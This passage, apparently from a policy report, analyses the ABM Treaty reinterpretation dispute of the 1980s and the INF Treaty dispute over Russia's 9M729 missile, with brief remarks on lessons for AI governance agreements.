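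The next day, in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, Nitze told McFarlane that the legal issue was "ambiguous" and that the administration did not need to settle it yet. The five-year, $26 billion research programme it had described to Congress in March fitted the traditional reading, even if Congress funded it in full. The Pentagon wanted to claim the extra freedom at once. Nitze thought that would start a quarrel with Congress, the allies and the Soviet Union over tests that were still some years off.

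He also warned that the new approach could weaken the American case against the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. Agreed Statement F exempts space-tracking radars without qualification, so someone who read it alone could accept the Soviet defence. The American accusation depended on reading it in light of the whole treaty. If the United States now read Statement D alone to justify testing lasers in space, it would be using the method it had rejected when Soviet officials defended their radar.

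Shultz announced a compromise on 14 October. He called the broad reading "fully justified" but said the point was moot because SDI would keep to the restrictive reading. *Constitutional Bait and Switch* (Koplow 1989) describes a similar move by the Ford administration in 1974 over the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans chemical weapons in war. The administration maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas and herbicides, but offered to renounce their first use as a matter of policy, with some exceptions. In both cases the government kept its legal claim but promised not to act on it, and could later withdraw that promise without changing its interpretation.

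### The broad reading and the replies to it

Sofaer's case began with Article II. In a 1986 law review article, he argued that an ABM system must both perform the stated function and consist of the types of component that existed in 1972. He pointed out that "ABM system" and "component" refer to the hardware of that period elsewhere in the treaty. In the Heritage paper *Weighing the Evidence*, Holmes and Weinrod (1987) added that the drafters could easily have written that the three components listed in Article II were only examples.

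Harbour replied that in English, a phrase such as "currently consisting of" adds information about a noun without narrowing it when it follows a comma. A comma is weak support for a limit on weapons, especially as the treaty has an equally authentic Russian text. John Rhinelander, the American delegation's legal adviser in 1972, argued more persuasively that Sofaer's reading makes the word "currently" redundant. Negotiators who wanted a closed list would have written "consisting of". Harbour conceded that some clauses, such as the permissions in Article III, concern only the hardware of 1972, but those clauses explicitly name missiles, launchers and radars.

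Sofaer's best-known argument was that the narrow reading makes Statement D superfluous. Article III already forbids the deployment of any ABM system it does not specifically allow. If the term "ABM system" covers future lasers, Article III bans their deployment too, so the parties did not need a separate statement about them. Lawyers generally avoid a reading that makes a provision redundant.

Defenders of the narrow reading answered that Statement D was not redundant when it was written, because the negotiators agreed on it before they settled the final wording of Article III. They also argued that it spells out a ban that Article III only implies and tells the parties how to lift that ban. It also supplies a standard missing from the articles, under which a new device counts as a component if it can substitute for an interceptor, launcher or radar. An adjunct, the negotiators' term for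 a device that merely helped one of these, would not count. Harbour added that the statement refers to "ABM systems based on other physical principles", a phrase that would make little sense if an ABM system could consist only of 1972 technology.

Advocates of the broad reading also relied on the word "created" in Statement D, arguing that if the parties expected somebody to create such systems, they must have allowed the work needed to create them. Nitze recorded that both governments took the word to include research, development and testing. Holmes and Weinrod noted that the drafters wrote "develop, test or deploy" where they meant all three, as in Article V, whereas Statement D concerns deployment. But a party could create a new system at a fixed site on land, where the treaty allows development and testing under either reading. Statement D therefore has something to regulate even if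 Article V bans the same work in space.

The Congressional Record's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) summarises another textual argument, made by the Republican staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The second paragraph of Article V bans launchers that reload automatically but does not mention lasers, which can fire continuously. The staff inferred that the whole article concerned 1972 technology. The inference is weak because that paragraph is expressly about launchers, while the first paragraph applies to "ABM systems or components" in general.

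The treaty's purpose also favours the narrow reading. Article I prohibits a defence of the national territory and any "base for such a defense". The broad reading would let either party test any number of space-based lasers, so a party could assemble much of a nationwide defence and call it a test programme. Sofaer did identify a weakness in the drafting, since Statement D deals with future technology indirectly and does not mention Article V. But the government he advised was not certain of the broad reading. The State Department insisted on calling it "fully justified" rather than "the legally correct interpretation", the phrase the Pentagon preferred.

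### What the negotiators told each other

Sofaer argued that the secret negotiating record showed Soviet negotiators refusing to limit future technology. If they had never accepted such a limit, the United States would be holding itself to a rule that did not bind its rival. Nitze shared this concern, writing in his 1985 memorandum that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems, but the Soviet side had resisted and only reluctantly agreed to limit deployment.

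The record consists mostly of American cables, instructions and notes of conversations. It shows that in August 1971 the American delegation, on President Richard Nixon's instructions, proposed a ban on mobile and space-based defences that covered interceptors, launchers, radars and "other devices to perform the functions of these components". Soviet negotiators asked how they could limit devices that nobody had specified, but the Americans' instructions forbade them to discuss which technologies they had in mind. The United States had a secret programme on ground-based lasers. Sofaer later rejected secrecy as an explanation, saying that the record was full of American references to lasers. Nitze recalled that Garthoff received permission to mention lasers only later in the talks, which reconciles the two accounts.

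The Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov proposed replacing the American list with the phrase "ABM systems and their components", which he said made "other devices" unnecessary. When the American delegate Sidney Graybeal questioned him on 15 September 1971, Karpov agreed that the Soviet text meant "any type of present or future components". Sofaer and Nitze thought he might have meant only future versions of familiar equipment, such as faster interceptors, but the words "any type" make that unlikely. Graybeal told the Senate in 1988 that the conversation had been longer than the notes show and that Karpov had understood him, although he was recalling it 17 years later.

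The word "currently" came from Raymond Garthoff, another member of the American delegation. In December 1971 he proposed a definition based on function, followed by the list of hardware. The Soviet negotiator Oleg Grinevsky suggested joining the two with a phrase such as "consisting of". Garthoff replied that both sides recognised there could be future systems, and proposed "currently consisting of". The next day Grinevsky said his delegation accepted this wording, and called that a significant concession to which some of his colleagues had strongly objected. Sofaer omitted this remark from the excerpts he released.

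The Republican staff drew the opposite conclusion from the same exchange. They argued that the Soviet side accepted the word "currently" only because Garthoff had also assured Grinevsky that the parties would settle any limits on future systems elsewhere in the treaty. Garthoff did give an assurance of this kind, but he was explaining that Article II contained definitions and no obligations, and the negotiators had already agreed in principle on the ban that became Article V. The Soviet objections in the record concern deployment at fixed sites, which Statement D later addressed.

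Sofaer himself conceded in 1987 that the parties believed Articles I, II and III together barred the deployment of devices based on other physical principles. The definition in Article II must then cover such devices, and it is hard to see why it would exclude them when Article V uses the same words.

Karpov's answer appears only in American notes, which weakens the case for the narrow reading. The delegations could have given it more weight through a formal exchange, as they did on mobile systems. In January 1972 the Americans formally asked whether the Soviet side agreed that the ban on mobile systems ruled out any launcher or radar that was not of a permanent fixed type. The Soviet delegation replied in April that there was "a general common understanding", and the exchange went into the published record. That record contains no similar exchange about future technology. Rhinelander recalled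 that in about April 1972 he wrote a memorandum listing points the delegation might look at again. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, a note of his meeting with Nitze in early 1987, the delegation decided not to return to Article V and future components, and everyone agreed on the narrow reading. That agreement was only among Americans, so it left a gap in the record agreed with the Soviet side. AI commitments that rest on leaders' remarks to reporters would have the same gap.

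### The Senate hearings and later practice

The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2, according to De Tar (1988), in *The Proposal for Reinterpreting the ABM Agreement*. When senators asked about lasers during the hearings, Defence Secretary Melvin Laird replied in writing that the treaty prohibited the development, testing and deployment of space-based ABM systems but did not restrict the development of lasers for fixed, land-based ones. James Buckley, one of the two senators who voted against the treaty, did so partly because Article V would prohibit testing a laser defence in space. His description of the treaty agreed with Laird's, which makes it less likely that his opposition had skewed it.

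Holmes and Weinrod cited other statements from 1972. Secretary of State William Rogers had written that the treaty "would not permit the deployment" of a system without interceptors, launchers and radars, and Gerard Smith, the chief negotiator, had testified that the parties could deploy one only after amending the treaty. Neither mentioned a ban on testing. But both statements are consistent with either reading, while Laird's answer contradicts the broad one. The Republican staff avoided this problem by giving weight only to statements by the president, the secretary of state and the head of the delegation, which excluded Laird's.

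Sofaer at first told Congress that the ratification record supported his interpretation. He withdrew the claim after critics found that his study had omitted or misdescribed important testimony, and he blamed young lawyers on his staff. He then argued that a president is not bound by everything officials tell the Senate about a treaty. The clearest statement of this position was a 1988 White House letter, which said that an explanation binds the president only if the executive communicated it authoritatively and the Senate clearly intended, generally understood and relied on it. Koplow calls this the Sofaer Doctrine. Few explanations would pass this test, because there is rarely proof of what all hundred senators relied on.

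These hearings matter mainly under American constitutional law. Between the United States and the Soviet Union, shared later practice (Article 31 of the Vienna Convention) counts for more than negotiating history (Article 32). Sofaer studied the negotiating history first and finished his study of later practice almost two years after McFarlane's announcement.

He acknowledged that American officials had consistently taken the narrow position in talks with the Soviet Union from 1973 to 1985. The executive's annual arms control reports to Congress also stated it. In June 1985, four months before the American change, Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in *Pravda* that Article V prohibited space-based lasers. By then the Soviet Union wanted to stop SDI, so his article was partly advocacy. A remark by Karpov in 1976, when no such programme existed, is better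 evidence. An American negotiator suggested using "currently" in another treaty to cover future missiles, and Karpov answered that the word suited the ABM Treaty "because of the unlimited duration". This implies that he thought the word extended the ABM Treaty's definition to later technology.

Senator Sam Nunn, the Democratic chairman of the Armed Services Committee, studied the text, the negotiating record, the Senate hearings and later practice, and concluded in 1987 that Sofaer's analyses were in "serious error". His findings carried weight because he had read the classified record and because the Senate's authority over treaties was at stake. Eight members of the 1972 delegation, including Smith, Garthoff and Rhinelander, endorsed the narrow reading in a joint letter. Nitze was the only senior American negotiator who disagreed. The evidence strongly favours the narrow reading, although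 the negotiators could have settled the question with one more agreed sentence.

### What counts as a component

When Nitze and Rhinelander met in early 1987, they disagreed about the two readings but agreed that their disagreement was not the central issue. Rhinelander said the real question was what counts as a component. Under the narrow reading, Article V prohibits testing a new device in space only if the device is an ABM system or component. A small laser that could not damage a missile is neither. At some level of power a laser would qualify, but the treaty does not specify that level.

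American officials had been relying on this gap under the narrow reading. Holmes and Weinrod counted 13 SDI projects that complied with that reading because they involved only research or tested "subcomponents" and "adjuncts" that could not do a component's job. One was the Airborne Optical Adjunct, an infrared telescope on a modified Boeing 767 that would track warheads and distinguish them from decoys. Rhinelander thought it could nearly replace a radar, and he considered it and Krasnoyarsk the two main questions then facing the treaty. An aircraft is mobile, so if the telescope could replace a radar, Article V would forbid testing it, even though the United States had adopted the reading that critics of SDI wanted.

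Nitze had discussed a remedy with Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. The two sides would list the new technologies and set a capability threshold for each, with separate figures for continuous and pulsed lasers. Either side could freely test devices below the threshold, and the two would agree on what counted as testing for missile defence for devices above it. Sensors would be unrestricted unless a party tested them together with a weapon. Nitze compared these thresholds to the treaty's figure of 3 million watt-square-metres for large radars. Without such an agreement, he thought the treaty did not limit tests of devices that the parties had not yet accepted as components. Rhinelander preferred a "rule of reason", which would have left each government to decide what was reasonable.

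Another Soviet idea reached Washington that March, when the American physicist Sidney Drell told Nitze that Roald Sagdeev, the head of the Soviet space programme, had suggested updating the list in Article II. The State Department later published a record of the conversation. Sagdeev's list would cover all sensors instead of only radars, and would count space stations as launchers and directed-energy weapons such as lasers as interceptors. The official Soviet position was simpler and much stricter. It allowed laboratory research on new technology but banned all testing of its components and elements in space, defined as starting at an altitude of 100 kilometres. The Americans considered asking for a higher altitude.

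The Soviet rule depended on what each side put into orbit, which the other could track, but it would also have banned tests of harmless equipment. Velikhov's thresholds would have allowed those tests, but a laser's power is difficult to judge from outside. American officials had long suspected that a laser at the Soviet test range of Sary Shagan could attack satellites. Soviet officials let Americans visit in July 1989, and the visitors found a 20-kilowatt laser and a group of much smaller ones, all hundreds of times too weak for missile defence. The building's five-megawatt electricity supply and large beam-pointing equipment may have misled American analysts. The treaty never included laser thresholds, but in 1997 the parties signed agreements that used numerical speed thresholds to separate strategic from shorter-range missile defences, as the Acronym Institute records.

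The weapon closest to a test was an ordinary rocket, a small interceptor that would launch from orbit and destroy its target by hitting it. Pentagon officials wanted to add it to Delta 181, a space experiment that the SDI office had planned as a test of sensors only, and they told Nitze that this was typical of the reasons for adopting the broad reading. In March 1987, in a second *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, this one addressed to Shultz, Nitze described the steps that would make such a test lawful.

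An interceptor launched in space to hit a missile looks like an "ABM interceptor missile", which Article V bans from space under either reading. The Pentagon's lawyers argued that it belonged in the class of "other physical principles" because it homed on infrared and ultraviolet light, whereas the interceptors of 1972 relied on radar. That made it a "hybrid", in their view, a familiar kind of component with a new kind of guidance. Nitze noted that the United States was already working on an infrared-guided interceptor in 1972 and that nobody then thought it exempt. Nor did anyone claim an exemption for the infrared-guided interceptors the Pentagon was developing for ground launch.

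Article VI was also a problem for the argument. If the rocket was not an ABM interceptor, it was another kind of missile, and Article VI forbids a party to give such missiles the ability to counter strategic missiles or to test them for that purpose. The launcher raised the same problem. The lawyers called the launcher a hybrid too because it carried a new type of sensor, but Nitze thought the designers had put the sensor there only for convenience.

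Some officials then proposed an even broader reading, under which a single new component would exempt every other component of the system. Nitze tested this reading on the Soviet Galosh interceptors around Moscow, which were subject to the treaty's limit of 100. If Soviet engineers gave the interceptors a new form of final guidance, the whole system would be free of nearly all the treaty's limits. Nitze wrote that common sense would reject that claim.

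Even if Sofaer's interpretation had been fully accepted, it might not have permitted this test. Holmes and Weinrod defended the hybrid argument by saying that the treaty gives no guidance on telling old technology from new. They were right about the lack of guidance, but they treated it as permission, which is hard to accept given the treaty's general ban on space-based interceptors. Nitze thought the problem began in 1972, when the Americans wanted to limit technologies they could not yet describe. They tried to ban anything capable of substituting for the known components, failed to get that wording into the articles, and accepted Statement D as a compromise. Nitze recommended going back to the Soviet Union to define components and what it meant to test them.

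### Relaxing an obligation by rereading it

In the autumn of 1985, the United States claimed the right to test weapons in space because its own lawyers had reinterpreted three provisions of the treaty. The Soviet Union had done nothing to change what the treaty allowed. Soviet officials called the new reading "a deliberate deceit", but they had no court to take it to, and better satellites or inspections could not have helped them. Under a conditional pause, a government could likewise reinterpret the limits on its own work and resume some of that work without waiting for the trigger.

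Sofaer presented the change as a choice for the president. In May 1987 he told reporters that his job was to inform Reagan about "the scope of his discretion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. For the administration's purposes, the broad reading only had to be defensible, not the best one, because the administration was judging its own claim. Even Nitze, who advised Shultz on the question, could not find out how far the Pentagon meant to take the broad reading. In March 1987 he complained that the SDI office refused to say which tests it wanted to run or how it would justify them.

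The argument from reciprocity deserves more sympathy. Nitze reported a long-standing view that the United States should not be bound by an interpretation the Soviet Union did not accept for itself. But the administration could have settled this by proposing a joint statement of the narrow reading. In July 1988 Soviet negotiators offered to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if the United States would abide by that reading, an offer that is hard to reconcile with the idea that they rejected it. The United States refused to link the two issues.

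A rival can also reinterpret the text. The Republican staff supported the broad reading but warned that the Soviet Union might claim a right to deploy new kinds of defence at fixed sites after discussing them with the United States, even without American consent. Statement D makes limits "subject to discussion" and agreement but does not specify what happens if the discussion fails.

In practice, Congress held the United States to the narrow reading. In early 1987, amid reports that the administration was leaning towards tests under the broad reading, Nunn warned Reagan of "a constitutional confrontation of profound dimensions". Later that year Congress barred SDI tests that went beyond the narrow reading, and renewed the restriction in later years. Drell doubted that the administration was giving up much. He told Nitze that for about a decade neither reading would hold back the necessary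 work, because engineers first had to cut the weight of an interceptor's guidance package from some 20 pounds to perhaps two (from 9 kilograms to under one), and would do this mostly in the laboratory. Nitze replied that his contacts in the SDI programme disagreed.

The dispute also delayed other agreements. Until September 1989 the Soviet Union refused to conclude a treaty reducing long-range nuclear weapons unless the two sides first agreed on what the ABM Treaty meant. Even after dropping that demand, it maintained that any American tests violating the narrow reading would be grounds for leaving the new treaty.

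In May 1988 the Senate approved the INF Treaty on the condition that the United States interpret it as the president and the Senate both understood it when the Senate consented. Adopting a different interpretation would require a statute or the Senate's consent to a later treaty or protocol. The shared understanding was to be based first on the text and the Senate's resolution, then on what the executive had told senators. Senator Arlen Specter tried to add the administration's stricter test for those statements, but the Senate rejected it 67 to 30.

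The condition made it harder for a president to abandon an established reading, but it gave the other party no rights and did not settle points that officials had failed to explain in 1988. Harbour expected it to have drawbacks, since senators would demand to see more of the negotiating record and agencies would fight over smaller points before their negotiators could speak. Koplow proposed a more flexible test for deciding when a reading has become fixed in American law. Its factors include how the other party has regarded the competing readings and whether the new one adds to a country's obligations or releases it from them.

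The George H. W. Bush administration kept the broad reading as its legal position. In July 1993 the Clinton administration told the Senate that the narrow reading was correct, reversing the 1985 reinterpretation without amending the treaty.

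## The 9M729 missile and a testing exception in the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over the 9M729, a Russian ground-launched cruise missile. The United States said the missile could fly well beyond 500 km, and Russia said it could not. A range limit is easier to define than the purpose of a radar, and the two governments did not dispute what the limit meant. American officials still took about six years after the first suspicious flights to accuse Russia publicly, partly because the treaty let each side test missiles of the banned range from land if it intended to deploy them on ships or aircraft.

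### Range, type and the testing exception

Article VI of the treaty bars each party from producing or flight-testing ground-launched missiles within the range limits (Reagan Library, 1987). Whether a missile falls within those limits depends on its "range capability", which Article VII(4) defines differently for ballistic and cruise missiles. For a new ballistic missile, which coasts for most of its flight, it is the greatest range to which its owner has tested it. For a cruise missile, which flies on wings like a small pilotless aircraft, it is the distance the missile can cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along the flight path, including any turns.

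The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* explains the difference. Ballistic missiles follow a predictable trajectory, while a cruise missile can change direction and come down well short of its maximum range. One observed flight therefore gives only a lower bound on that range, and analysts also have to estimate the missile's weight and fuel capacity.

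The rule for ballistic missiles was easy to check but easy to get around. In 1988 the lead American negotiator, Maynard Glitman, told senators that one test beyond 5,500 km would take a ballistic missile outside the treaty, even if every later test was shorter. The State Department then qualified his answer in a letter, saying that the missile might still count if it had flown the long test in a different configuration. The department did not say whether the Soviet Union agreed. Russia later flew its RS-26 ballistic missile about 5,800 km in one successful test and about 2,050 km in two others, and the United States did not accuse it of a violation over these tests. A party could not use this method with a cruise missile, because the missile's legal range did not depend on how far the party chose to fly it in tests. But foreign observers then had to work out how far the missile could have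 flown.

Article VII also contains several type rules, which attribute a capability that one item has shown in a test to every item of the same type. Under paragraph 2, if one ground-launched cruise missile is an intermediate-range missile, so is every other missile of its type. Under paragraph 8, once a launcher has contained or launched a particular ground-launched missile, all launchers of the same type count as launchers for that missile. Paragraph 7 applies the same principle to launchers that a party has tested. An accuser did not need evidence about every missile and launcher in the field, but it did have to show that two items were of the same type, and "type" is not among the 15 terms that Article II defines.

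Engineers developing a missile for a ship or an aircraft often prefer to test it on land, where a launch is cheaper and instruments can follow the flight more easily. Under the exception in paragraph 11, a cruise missile tested this way did not count as ground-launched if it was launched at a test site, from a fixed launcher that the party used only for tests and that looked different from the launchers of ground-based missiles. Satellites could help to check those conditions. But the missile also had to be "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode", a condition that depended on its intended use. During a missile's development, only its owner knows for certain how it will be deployed. Exceptions in AI compute rules could create the same difficulty.

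### The two series of flights

The United States gave its fullest public account of the violation in a briefing to reporters on 30 November 2018, more than four years after it first made the accusation. That account, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, says that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s. The Novator design bureau started flight tests late in that decade and finished them by 2015. It first flew the missile "well over" 500 km from a fixed launcher, then flew it less than 500 km from a mobile one. By combining the results, Russia obtained a missile that could fly a prohibited distance from a mobile launcher.

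Each series looked lawful on its own. The long flights were consistent with paragraph 11 if the missile was meant for the navy, which was getting the Kalibr, a cruise missile of similar range. The short flights were consistent with a ground-launched missile that could not reach 500 km, such as the 9M728, which Russia already fired from the mobile Iskander-M launcher. An observer who saw only the short flights would have had trouble telling whether the missile had landed with fuel left.

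If both series involved the same kind of missile, neither explanation works. The long flights show that its range, as paragraph 4 defines it, exceeds 500 km. The launches from a truck are strong evidence that Russia meant to use it on land, in which case paragraph 11 did not cover the long flights. The short flights were breaches too, because Article VI prohibits flight-testing such a missile over any distance.

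No missile can fly in both test series, because its first flight destroys it, but the type rule connects the two. Under paragraph 2, the accuser can apply the range shown by one 9M729 to every other ground-launched 9M729, including those that flew only a short distance from a truck. Paragraphs 7 and 8 extend the ban to all launchers of the type that fired those missiles. Russia could therefore have broken the treaty even if no 9M729 had flown 500 km from a mobile launcher.

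The public case was weakest in its claim that the missiles were the same. Coats offered no evidence of this that outsiders could check, and he gave no distances or dates. He said that Russia had tested permitted cruise missiles at the same site and probably expected this to hide the violation. Rose Gottemoeller, the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, had described the same difficulty to Congress in 2015. She said the United States knew in 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile but had no reason to assume it was for use on land, and learned that only later in the test series.

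Outside experts considered whether Russia had instead tested a naval missile from the wrong sort of land launcher. In 2014 a Russian press report quoted a defence ministry source who said that a cruise missile had flown 2,600 km in 2013, and that it was launched from a "ground-based platform" to save money. Such a test would have been a narrower violation, and the dispute would have been over whether the launcher was fixed and distinguishable. Gottemoeller rejected the idea that the breach was merely technical, and American officials consistently described the weapon as a ground-launched missile.

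### What Washington disclosed

The Congressional Research Service's chronology, which relies partly on press reports, shows how slowly the American case became public.

| Date | Audience | What the United States disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | Congress | Concern about Russian cruise missile tests |
| May 2013 | Russia | First complaint in diplomatic talks |
| January 2014 | NATO allies | A briefing on the suspected violation |
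| July 2014 | Public | A formal finding of violation, without the missile's name or the evidence |
| 2015 | Public | A statement that the ban covered all missiles and launchers of the type |
| 2017 | Public | A list of the kinds of information already given to Russia, including test coordinates |
| November 2017 | Public | The Russian designation, 9M729 |
| November 2018 | Public | The two series of flights |

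Some members of Congress suspected that the Obama administration had held the matter back to protect its arms control agenda, and two senators asked whether it had done so to help New START through the Senate in 2010. Gottemoeller gives a less political reason for at least part of the delay. If the long flights looked like lawful tests of a naval missile, an accusation in 2009 would have been premature. Her account does not explain why the administration told Congress in 2011 but waited until 2013 to confront Russia.

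The United States gave Russia more information than it gave the public. According to an opinion article setting out the American case in The Moscow Times (2019), American officials had raised the issue more than thirty times, and technical experts had met six times. The United States had also named the companies involved and given Russia the designation of the launcher's chassis. Coats said that Russian officials kept asking for more because they wanted to find out how the United States had detected the tests.

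By withholding the missile's name, Washington made it easier for Russia to deny that the missile existed. Russia acknowledged the 9M729 only after Washington published the designation. Arms Control Wonk (2015) had discussed the name publicly two years earlier, quoting a Russian institute's announcement that a ground-based system with the 9M728 and 9M729 had completed state trials.

Even close allies were slow to endorse the American finding of a violation. In July 2018, NATO leaders would say only that a violation was "the most plausible assessment", and their defence ministers repeated the phrase in October. The Netherlands announced on 27 November that it had independent confirmation, according to Topychkanov, Kile and Davis in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, and a week later all the allies endorsed the finding. The Dutch statement is useful evidence because the government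 claimed a source other than Washington, but it did not show the underlying intelligence to outside experts.

### The Russian denial and the display

Russian officials denied any violation from the start and complained that the United States had produced no proof. After acknowledging the 9M729, they said it was an improved version of the Iskander-M system's cruise missile and could not reach 500 km. On 26 November 2018 Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said Russia had fired it to its maximum range on 18 September 2017, at the Kapustin Yar test range, and it had flown less than 480 km. That flight took place about two years after the test programme Coats described had ended, so it could not show what had happened in the earlier tests. It was evidence of the missile's range only if the missile had started with a full tank.

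On 23 January 2019 Russia's defence ministry showed a launcher and a missile container to foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveevskiy, the commander of Russia's missile troops and artillery, gave the 9M729's maximum range as 480 km, 10 km less than the 9M728's. According to the defence publication Janes, he said that a more powerful warhead and a more accurate guidance system had lengthened the missile, and its container by 53 cm, but that the booster, engine and fuel load were unchanged. He also said that soldiers could not add fuel in the field because the missile left the factory in a sealed container.

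If those statements were true, the missile was lawful. Paragraph 4 defines a missile's range as how far it can fly in its standard design mode, so a missile that leaves the factory with fuel for 480 km has a range of 480 km. But the audience saw a container and a diagram, neither of which reveals the size of a fuel tank. Topychkanov and Davis, in *Russian–United States nuclear arms control and disarmament*, considered it unclear whether the container held a 9M729 at all. The United States and most of its NATO allies did not attend, and American officials said that a static display could not resolve questions about the missile's range in flight.

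Matveevskiy also said that every surface-to-surface missile except intercontinental ones tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had flown less than the treaty's lower limit. This appears to contradict Coats directly. Pavel Podvig, an independent analyst of Russian nuclear forces, looked for ways both men could have been telling the truth. Matveevskiy might have left out naval missiles, which did not appear in the table he showed. But that omission would not reconcile the two accounts, because Coats had said that the missile in the long flights was the 9M729 itself.

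The long flights could also have taken place elsewhere. Podvig thought this unlikely because the exception in paragraph 11 applied only at a test site, and as far as he could tell Russia had declared only two under the treaty, Kapustin Yar and Plesetsk. Testing a naval missile from land anywhere else would have been a separate violation, unless Russia had declared another site later. Paragraph 11 does not list the permitted sites, so this conclusion depends on reading "test site" to mean a declared one. Coats's remark that the tests came from the same site also pointed to Kapustin Yar. Podvig advised Washington to say publicly that Matveevskiy's statement was false, if it was. The United States instead repeated that Russia had tested the missile to prohibited ranges, without publishing the flight data.

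An analyst quoted in The Moscow Times (2017) doubted that Russia could have tested a missile of this range from Kapustin Yar in secret. Long-range missiles fired from there land in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, and short-range ones land nearby, but an intermediate-range flight would need the cooperation of a Central Asian state. This argument is good for ballistic missiles but weaker for a cruise missile, which can turn repeatedly and cover well over 500 km without leaving Russia.

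### An estimate from Russia's own dimensions

In The Insider's *With neighbors like these*, the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann used Russia's description of the 9M729 to estimate its range. He took a length of 6.73 metres and a diameter of 51.3 cm, deducted space for the other parts, and calculated that about 407 kg of a dense jet fuel would fit inside. If the missile has the Kalibr's engine and cruises at 800 km/h, it would burn about 188 kg an hour and could fly for 2.16 hours, covering 1,728 km. At the same rate, a 480 km flight would need only about 113 kg, little more than a quarter of what he thought the missile could hold.

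The exact figure depends on assumptions about the engine, the fuel and the internal layout, but the margin is so large that moderate errors would not bring it below 500 km. As Hoffmann recognised, the method suggests that the shorter 9M728 (also known as the R-500) could also exceed the limit, yet the United States expressly said that this was not the missile it was complaining about. Either the 9M728 was a second violation that the United States did not allege, or Russia deliberately gave it a small tank, in which case it could have done the same with the 9M729. Hoffmann's calculation shows that the claim of 480 km needed much better evidence than Russia supplied, but the outside dimensions alone cannot prove how much fuel the 9M729 carried.

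### Russia's charges against the United States

Russia also accused the United States of three violations. The two governments agreed on most of the facts in these cases, so the treaty text is more useful for judging them than for judging the 9M729.

Russia's most prominent charge concerned Aegis Ashore, an American missile defence system in Romania, with a second site planned in Poland. The system uses a version of the Mk-41 launcher, which on ships can fire Tomahawk cruise missiles as well as interceptors. Russia said that putting the launcher on land made it a cruise missile launcher prohibited by the treaty.

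Article II(4) defines a ground-launched cruise missile launcher as one "for launching" such a missile, and the type rules in Article VII depend on what a launcher has contained or launched and how it has been tested. A Tomahawk fired from a ship is not a ground-launched missile, so the Mk-41's use at sea did not make the version in Romania unlawful. Washington could condemn the 9M729 and defend its own launchers without contradicting itself, because the treaty classified cruise missiles by their capability but launchers largely by what a party had done with them.

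Russia's practical worry was more reasonable than its legal argument. American officials said that the land version lacked the software, fire control hardware and other equipment needed for Tomahawks, but satellites cannot detect software. Some earlier arms control agreements had required visible differences between similar systems with different purposes, but the INF Treaty did not require them here. If the United States had loaded cruise missiles into the launchers in Romania, it would have broken the treaty, and Russia would have had little warning.

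Russia's second charge, the weakest of the three, was about the target missiles the United States uses to test its interceptors. One of these, the Hera, used motors from retired Minuteman II missiles and flew about 1,000 km. Article VII(12) permits research boosters that would otherwise be prohibited missiles, if their stages are of existing types and do not come from missiles the treaty eliminated. A party may use these boosters only to test other objects, and may launch them only from fixed, above-ground launchers at listed sites, with no more than 35 launchers at a time. The treaty did not eliminate Minuteman, and a target is used to test the interceptor. The treaty's definition also requires a ground-launched missile to be a "weapon-delivery vehicle", which the Hera was not, because it had never carried a warhead. Russia added that some targets might contain guidance parts from eliminated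 Pershing missiles, but the treaty let the parties remove and reuse those parts.

The charge about armed drones has more support in the text. Article II(2) defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. A drone that carries bombs, takes off from the ground and can fly over 500 km seems to fit. The Congressional Research Service suggested that a drone may not count as unmanned, because a pilot on the ground controls it, but "unmanned" ordinarily means that nobody is on board.

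The better American argument was that a drone returns to its base and flies again, while a missile destroys itself. Article II does not mention this distinction, but other parts of the treaty imply it. Paragraph 4 measures a cruise missile's range up to "the point of impact", and a drone that lands safely has no point of impact. The treaty also regulates launchers throughout, and most large drones take off from a runway. On balance the text supports the American position, but the drafters in 1987 wrote a definition broad enough to cover an aircraft they did not have in mind, and a short clause excluding reusable aircraft would have settled the matter.

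### The ultimatum, the withdrawal and China

After Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, European allies persuaded him to give Russia a last period to comply. On 4 December, Pompeo issued a 60-day ultimatum demanding that Russia verifiably destroy all 9M729 missiles, their launchers and associated equipment. The United States promised not to test, produce or deploy any prohibited missile during that time.

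If Russia had fired even one 9M729 from a standard Iskander-M launcher, the type rule would have prohibited every launcher of that type, including those that held only lawful missiles. This demand would then have covered all of them, and Podvig thought it very hard to imagine Russia agreeing to destroy them. At the January display, Russia presented a different launcher for the 9M729. If it had used only that kind in the tests, fewer launchers would have been affected.

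When the two sides met in Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russia offered to show the 9M729 and demonstrate that the missile could not reach a prohibited range, in exchange for a US demonstration that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state, refused because an inspection of the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". Her objection was sound for a brief inspection of a missile chosen by Russia. Access to the fuel tank and the records of the disputed flights would have been more informative, but no public account suggests that Russia offered it. The treaty's verification commission had met in 2016 and 2017 without resolving the dispute.

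Ryabkov also argued that a party could not legally suspend the treaty and that any American test during a suspension would be a breach. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019 anyway, and Putin signed the formal order for Russia's own suspension on 4 March. The American withdrawal took effect on 2 August, and 16 days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned.

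Trump's second reason was China, which had a large missile force, most of it with ranges that the United States and Russia had given up. Because China had broken no promise, its missiles could support withdrawal under Article XV, which set the same test of supreme interests as the ABM Treaty's withdrawal clause, but not a claim of material breach. Trump's announcement combined the two grounds, so it is hard to say whether Russian compliance would have saved the treaty. The Obama administration had accused Russia of a violation while trying to preserve the treaty, which is some evidence that the charge was not simply a pretext.

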